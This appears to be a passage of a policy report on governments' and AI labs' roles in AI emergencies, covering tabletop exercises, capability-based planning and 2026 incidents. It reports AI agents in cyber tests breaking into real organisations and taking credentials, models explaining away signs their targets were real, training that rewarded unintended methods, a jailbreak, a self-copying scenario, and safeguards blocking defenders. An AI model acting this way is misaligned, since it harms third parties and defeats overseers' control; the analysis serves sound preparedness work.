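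*Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026), from RAND, has a more useful list of tasks for companies. It draws on observations from five tabletop exercises, interviews and earlier research. It suggests that frontier developers, cloud providers and companies using AI in risky settings set up dedicated risk teams, formal routes for escalating problems, and written safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe). Smaller users could start by naming a responsible executive and listing where they use AI. An escalation route inside a company would be a good start, but it has to lead to someone outside the company who is expecting the call.

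### Labs and officials in the same exercise

At least one exercise in 2026 brought American labs and security officials together. Sunnylands (2026), a retreat centre in California, reports that from 7 to 9 May it and RAND hosted senior national security officials from six federal agencies, congressional staff from both parties, researchers, and leaders of several of the most advanced AI labs. The group responded in real time to a simulated crisis called "cyber surprise".

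The guest list comes closest to what the proposal for shared scenarios calls for, though the hosts mention no regulators. The discussions were off the record, and the hosts reported little except that participants formed new relationships, shared concerns about the speed of AI progress, and doubted whether existing systems could keep up. Secrecy may well have made people more candid, especially lab leaders worried about legal risk. But any agreement on who does what stayed among the participants, so a duty officer who wasn't invited can't act on it.

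The US Army has held a different kind of joint exercise, AI Table Top Exercise 2.0. According to Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*, executives from 14 technology companies met officers from the army and US Cyber Command to discuss a crisis scenario set in the Pacific in 2027. In the scenario, an enemy was using AI to attack army networks in waves that adapted to the defences, arguably faster than people could respond. Each executive suggested a response, and officers and officials asked questions.

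Participants didn't settle how much freedom the army should give its own AI agents to fight back. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, came away wanting a policy that allows agents more autonomy as the threat grows. The army planned to buy some of the tools suggested in the exercise and test them with two cyber defence units, using money set aside beforehand. This follow-up was unusually quick, and it fits the pattern from GridEx and Cygnus, where organisations carried out the steps they could take alone.

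The companies attended as advisers and potential suppliers, and the dangerous AI belonged to an enemy, so nobody had to ask what the army would do if the attacking agents came from one of the 14 companies. At the Ottawa workshop, too, industry people and intelligence officers discussed dangers without assigning responses. Companies are probably more willing to attend when they are there to help, but organisers who want to learn about roles will have to run at least one exercise in which the companies are part of the problem.

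### From scenarios to capabilities

Mengesha and colleagues use the example of an unreleased model copying itself to rented cloud computers to show how a scenario can lead to a list of tasks. Without judging how likely the event is, a government can ask who would detect the copying if it happened today, which agency would be responsible, whom that agency should consult, and what legal power would let it make the cloud company switch the machines off.

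Their August 2026 paper turns this into a procedure called capability-based planning, which defence and homeland security planners have used for years:

1. **Build a library of scenarios.** They take four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attack and AI-assisted cyberattack. In each class they pick three yes-or-no features, such as whether somebody intends the harm, and look for scenarios covering the eight combinations. This makes it harder to fill the library with variations on one fear, as the terrorism-heavy National Planning Scenarios did. The library has 28 scenarios.
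2. **List what a government might have to do.** Each capability pairs an action with a target, such as "contain" with "computing power". There are 65.
3. **Rate each capability in each scenario.** Raters first answer three yes-or-no questions. Does the scenario call for it? Could a competent government do it in time without special preparation? Would the response fail without it? They then score from 1 to 3 how much it would help and how much harm it would do to others.
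4. **Choose a rule for setting priorities.** A "no-regret" rule counts the scenarios in which a capability applies, helps at least moderately and does less than the worst degree of harm. A stricter rule counts only those in which it changes the outcome of the crisis.

In the pilot, the researchers did the rating themselves, covering 13 of the 65 capabilities and rating each at most twice, so they present the results as an illustration. All but one of the 13 were capabilities a government usually couldn't improvise. Existing institutions could partly handle the biological and cyber scenarios but were much less ready for loss of control or a seizure of power. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, and the response would fail if any one of them was missing. If that is right, a government that has prepared most of them may be little better off than one that has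 prepared none.

Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under nearly every rule, so a government could start on them before deciding which future it fears most. Under the strict rule, however, mobilising institutions was decisive in only 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing a model already in use was decisive in 32 per cent. Coordination helps in almost every scenario, but someone still has to be able to shut the model down. Similarly, the emergency services in Manchester had excellent principles for working together, but too few paramedics went into the room. The percentages could easily change with more raters, though the distinction between helpful and decisive measures seems right.

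Mengesha and colleagues suggest that allied governments share the scenario library. Its threat descriptions come from published sources rather than intelligence reports, so governments could exchange it without classification problems. Labs could share it too, since it contains no trade secrets. This would avoid two of the barriers to joint planning, but a library built from public sources leaves out what each organisation knows and the others don't. A sensible use would be to circulate the public scenarios and have each lab and agency work through them privately using its own secret information, then report only what it would do and what it would need from others.

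The method has other gaps, most of which the researchers acknowledge. It assumes a generally competent government, so each country would need to check what its own government can do. The researchers deliberately left out triggers, so the method doesn't specify when to act. Nobody has the job of using it. In the UK the obvious place for it is the National Capabilities Assessment, which tested 23 response capabilities in 2026, but the government's risk register classes AI as a long-running problem rather than a possible sudden emergency. Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead institution for each class of AI crisis and checking which relationships with labs, suppliers and foreign regulators already exist. Neither would cost much, and a government could do both without finishing the other 52 capabilities.

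### China's emergency plan

China has added AI to an emergency plan that already assigns roles. In February 2025 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a revised national emergency plan that names AI security among the risks to prepare for. Two months later Xi Jinping told the Politburo that the country needed early-warning and emergency response systems for AI.

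The national plan sorts emergencies into four levels of severity, and higher levels of government take over when an emergency grows beyond what lower ones can handle. This answers some of the questions that held up the European ministers, because there is a chain of authority with the party at the top. A Chinese lab, its regulator and the security services all answer to the same leadership, which can order them to follow one plan.

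A general plan still doesn't define a level-one AI emergency, and Chinese officials could disagree about the definition as easily as German ones. A single chain of command also gives few people a reason to record dissent. If China's leadership misjudges the threat, every organisation below it will prepare for the wrong emergency, and foreign governments would find out only when a Chinese model caused trouble on their networks. The back channel that RAND's players wanted would also be useful in that case.

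### Nobody has measured the disagreement

Supporters of shared scenarios argue that writing or rehearsing them brings organisations closer together. Testing this would require recording how far participants disagreed before and after an exercise, and none of the organisers appears to have published such a comparison. At the end of Robot Insurgency, the facilitator asked players to look back on their first decisions, but the analysis relies on notes of the discussion. CISA reported that people learned whom to contact, and Sunnylands reported new relationships. Both reports are probably true, but they don't show whether a lab and an agency would now give the same answer to the same question.

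A simple way to measure agreement before and after an exercise would be to count the pairs of participants who give the same answer. Suppose twelve people from labs, regulators and agencies each privately name the official who could order a model offline. Before the exercise, five name one official, four name a second and three name a third. Of the 66 possible pairs, 19 agree, or 29 per cent. If ten people name the same official afterwards and two name another, 46 pairs agree, or 70 per cent.

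The organisers could then ask a lawyer whether the ten are right. Questions about roles usually have an answer that somebody can look up or decide, so rising agreement on the correct official is clear progress. Agreement about the threat is harder to interpret, because participants may have converged on the danger the organisers had in mind. It would help to also ask participants for probabilities and reasons, and to check whether the views of people from different organisations moved towards each other or towards the script.

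To test for common knowledge, the organisers could also ask each participant to predict the others' answers. Asking everyone again six months later would show how much had lasted.

RAND is better placed than most to do this, because it repeats each scenario with new people and already plans to run Robot Insurgency again with prepared playbooks for participants to criticise. It could randomly assign the playbooks to half the groups and include lab staff in some of them. Ten runs, as many as it held for Viral Uplift, would be a small sample for a statistical test but far more than anyone has now. The questionnaires would add perhaps ten minutes to a two-hour exercise.

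## AI incidents of 2026 as a test of agreed roles

Organisers of an exercise choose the crisis and can end it after two hours, but in the summer of 2026 labs and governments had to deal with several real AI incidents. Their accounts help show who knew what and when, who could act, and how much they had agreed beforehand.

These cases are limited evidence. There are only a handful, and they aren't independent, because one company's disclosure led another to look for incidents of its own. The fullest accounts come from the companies involved, which had to consider how customers and investigators would react. Nobody can know how the summer would have gone if the labs and agencies had rehearsed for such incidents together. The dates are probably the most reliable part, since different parties recorded some of them separately.

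### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same new model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), at 5:21 on the Friday afternoon three days later the company received an order placing both models under export controls, which normally keep sensitive technology from foreigners. The order barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

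The letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later confirmed that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same code.

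The government gives a different account. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports a senior official's view that the company's reckless response to the concerns had damaged the government's trust. If so, Anthropic's reaction mattered as much as the flaw, and the company could not have learned from any test result that it was about to lose its models.

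Anthropic and the US government had worked together on testing for nearly two years, and US officials and the UK AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before its release. But Anthropic and the government had no agreement on what should follow a worrying result. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) notes that the order came only ten days after Trump had set up a voluntary scheme for vetting models. The scheme gave nobody the power to recall a model, so officials used a law meant to keep technology from foreigners, and American users lost access too. Egan (2026), a former legal adviser to the State Department and the National Security Council, calls the step "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

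### The terms of return

The government restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a "fragile truce". Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic says researchers at the government's testing centre, CAISI, examined the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong.

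Anthropic also committed to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks, set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a common voluntary standard for the industry. These are response roles of a kind, and they are more specific than anything in the reports on the RAND exercises, but they bind only one company. According to the law firm Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter lifting the controls reserves the right to reimpose them if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments, but gives no criteria for doing so. The two sides had therefore agreed on some of the company's tasks but not on what would bring the controls back.

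Anthropic acknowledged that governments have no agreed standard for when to act. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a scale for jailbreaks, which would score each on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it makes possible
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

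A scale like this could become a useful trigger, but officials may not see it as neutral, because its first criterion is the point on which Anthropic defended itself in June. The proposal also leaves open whose score would count if a company rated a jailbreak as minor and the government rated it as severe, which is the same weakness as in the canteen game.

Other companies were soon affected. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the White House later told OpenAI to pause the release of more powerful models. According to Spencer Fane, five Democratic senators wrote to several cabinet members on 3 August to ask which agencies judge a model's risk, which ones decide on restrictions, and how a company can challenge a decision. Officials would normally settle such questions before using a power, but they had already been using this one for two months.

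### Cybersecurity tests that reached real organisations

To measure how well their models can hack, labs set them exercises with some safeguards switched off. In July 2026 the public learned that models had gone beyond these exercises and broken into real organisations' systems.

The first case involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion that AI agents carried out from start to finish. The company's staff had found the intrusion, stopped it and told law enforcement, but they didn't know whose model the agents were using. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether OpenAI's data was safe.

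OpenAI gives its own account in its technical report of 26 August. On 19 July a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity in the company's internal systems, and staff began stopping the test responsible about five and a half hours later. At that point they saw no connection with Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted the company again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

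The incident was a real hidden profile, a situation in which each party holds only part of the information needed. Hugging Face knew that agents had attacked it but not whose they were, and OpenAI knew that its agents had misbehaved but not where they had been. The two companies were in contact three days before they connected the two events, but their first conversation was about something else. Nothing suggests that either was hiding anything.

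OpenAI could have stopped the agents sooner. On 27 June responders traced suspicious activity to the same kind of test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July staff found that agents had taken over an internal service. They rebuilt it, and the tests resumed on 7 July, four days before the agents got into Hugging Face. The leaders responsible for incident response did not understand what the earlier signs meant. OpenAI accepts that some of those signs could have prompted an earlier response.

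The on-call staff were in much the same position as the European officials in the FlowGPT exercise, who had no agreed threshold for a crisis. OpenAI says the behaviour didn't fit its usual categories of safety and security incidents. It is now writing triggers graded by severity, and rules on which teams must take part and who may pause a test, isolate a system or have outsiders notified. OpenAI had an incident response plan and a full-time security team but still had to write these rules after the event, so a lab and a government agency are unlikely to have had better shared rules.

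Hugging Face also ran into a problem that a short planning exercise could have found. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, the open-weight Chinese model that CAISI had chosen to assess. OpenAI (2026) reports that it has since given Hugging Face access to its programme for trusted defenders. Any lab could arrange such access in advance for the companies most likely to need it.

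### Who was told, and in what order

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had received a briefing by 23 July, according to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026). The FBI seems to have heard of the break-in before OpenAI knew of its own part in it. People close to the investigation say so in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), and the dates in the companies' accounts are consistent with this. Hugging Face had alerted the authorities, but only OpenAI could switch the agents off.

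OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began the review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber tests that day and had identified three incidents by the next day. An outside partner had built the test environments, which had live internet access by mistake. Two of the three affected organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

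The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July and found that agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Unlike Anthropic, the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the institute declared an incident, stopped its tests and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber defence agency, on the same day.

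| Whose tests | Who noticed first | Who learned next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face, by 16 July | Law enforcement and the public by 16 July, OpenAI on 20 July, the White House by 23 July |
| Anthropic | Anthropic, 23–24 July | Its testing partner and the victims on 27 July, the public on 30 July |
| UK AI Security Institute | The institute, 28 July | The National Cyber Security Centre on 28 July, the public on 4 August |

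Only the British case had a clear line to a security agency from the start. That is probably more because the institute is part of a government department, whose staff would know whom to call about a breach, than because of foresight about AI. The case still supports giving labs an equally ordinary way to reach a security agency.

Anthropic's July account doesn't mention telling any government, though the company may well have done so privately. Four weeks earlier it had promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. Read literally, that promise doesn't cover a model that breaks into a company during the lab's own test. Anthropic and the government had written their agreement to fit the June crisis, and the next one was different. Working through a few more scenarios might have led them to choose broader wording.

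On the other hand, Anthropic disclosed after its rival did, whereas a lab in the prisoner's dilemma would have kept quiet. Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic published failures that at least two of the victims hadn't spotted. Going second may be less embarrassing, or staying silent may look riskier once people have started asking. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that Meta also reported incidents in the following weeks, and The Indian Express carried a similar report about Google's Gemini in September. Once one lab has disclosed, the incentives may be closer to those of the assurance game.

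### What the law required

OpenAI may have had no legal duty in the United States to report the Hugging Face incident. California, New York and Illinois require developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents", which their laws define identically. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that three of the four categories apply only if somebody suffers actual harm, with bodily injury as the minimum. The fourth applies only if the model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The incident might meet some of these conditions, but it is far from clear that it meets all of them.

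Arnold and Llerena object that nobody can establish such facts without the investigation that a report is supposed to start. Any trigger therefore needs to be something responders can recognize while they are still confused, so "a model reached a system outside its test" is a better trigger than "a model deceived its developer".

Sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the testing framework the White House showed companies in early August, about two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, had no process for publicly reporting incidents caused by unreleased models. It also left open which models it covered and how companies should engage the government. Officials did not let anyone photograph or scan the document, so companies were working largely from memory. Everyone at the meeting knew the others had seen the framework, but without a text to check, they could easily remember it differently.

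### OpenAI's pauses

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI shut down in stages the research model mainly responsible. It reported that all work on that family of models had stopped by 23 July, and on 25 July it ended all training and use of the model itself. On 29 July staff found and shut down another saved version from the same family. OpenAI was working on its own computers and nobody disputed its authority, but it still took six days to find everything it meant to turn off. Plans for a government to order a model offline should allow for similar delays.

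On 18 August OpenAI announced a wider, two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, according to Axios. Later that month it was still holding back some work, including the release of its next model, Astra. After another research model gained limited internet access, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, as it describes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

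OpenAI made these decisions itself. Its technical report describes an internal group of safety leaders who advise management, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board that oversees safety. Its account of the initial response names lawyers, the security company CrowdStrike, two outside research organisations and the affected companies, but no public body. Officials may have had informal influence, since the White House had already asked OpenAI to hold back releases that summer. But nobody in government had a defined role in deciding when the pauses should start or end, and no outside body had to confirm that the problem was fixed.

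OpenAI has since built a central system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This is an improvement, and it partly settles roles inside one company.

Anthropic also paused on its own. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company suspended outside cyber tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and halted some riskier training for several weeks. It then required outside testers to confirm that the test environment is sealed before starting, tell the model what is out of bounds, and monitor tests as they run. Each lab could take such steps without an agreement between rivals, which also avoided the competition law problem.

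### Whether earlier scenarios helped

Hugging Face's disclosure, Anthropic's accounts of its incidents and OpenAI's description of its initial response do not credit any earlier joint exercise. This is only weak evidence that exercises made no difference, because a company has little reason to mention a tabletop exercise from two years before in a technical report, and an engineer who knew whom to phone because of one might not mention it either.

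OpenAI had taken part in CISA's exercise of June 2024, which rehearsed an attack on an AI system. CISA did not disclose the scenario, though an official told Axios that it explored "threats we are seeing now". That was a sensible choice at the time, but the threats of 2024 did not yet include what happened in 2026, when a lab's own model attacked a third party during a safety test.

A familiar scenario did shape one response. Hugging Face wrote that the attack matched the "agentic attacker" that the industry had been forecasting, which probably helped its staff to accept quickly that they were dealing with AI agents. But the forecasts were about criminals or spies, and Hugging Face considered only that somebody had jailbroken a commercial model or was running an open-weight one without restrictions. It was actually an unreleased model taking a test. The shared scenario had predicted the method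 but not who was behind it, which responders need to know to decide whom to call.

### Did the incidents bring views closer?

The labs' own explanations have converged. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment (giving a model the right goals), because its models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. Anthropic (2026) withdrew that judgement in September, after finding a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. It had also concluded that its models tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real, and were willing to risk harm to finish a task. OpenAI had meanwhile found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for using unintended methods. Both companies now blame the models' behaviour as well as the test environments. Anthropic took about six weeks to change its mind, even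 with full access to the transcripts, so outsiders could only guess at the explanation in July.

Labs and the government agree on less. By 31 August Anthropic wanted a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to pace its work, as soon as possible. Security agencies were worried about Chinese copying. On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models on an "industrial" scale, according to The Next Web. The two concerns are compatible, and agencies that watch adversaries will naturally talk about them. But the concerns lead to different priorities, because someone worried mainly about Chinese copying has a reason to keep American labs moving fast.

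President Trump's position changed several times that autumn:

- On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported.
- On 29 September he signed the accord with six companies.
- In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", according to Reuters, as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China.
- On 19 November, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

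The incidents probably contributed to the change, since the accord followed the disclosures and deals with the same danger. But lab leaders, members of Congress and voters were all pressing him at the time, so nobody can isolate the incidents' effect. The agreement is also narrow. By November almost everyone in the argument accepted that models could break into real systems, but they still disagreed about how much worse things could get and whether the law should respond.

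In November Amodei proposed legislation that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called it "regulatory capture", according to Axios, meaning that big companies would use the rules to protect themselves. Yet in June the same administration had sent a letter, after a few hours' work, that took a model away from all its users. Anthropic said at the time that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a process set out in law. The company and the White House both accept, in practice, that the government may sometimes stop a model. They have not agreed on who decides, on what evidence, or how to give the company more warning than it got that Friday afternoon in June.
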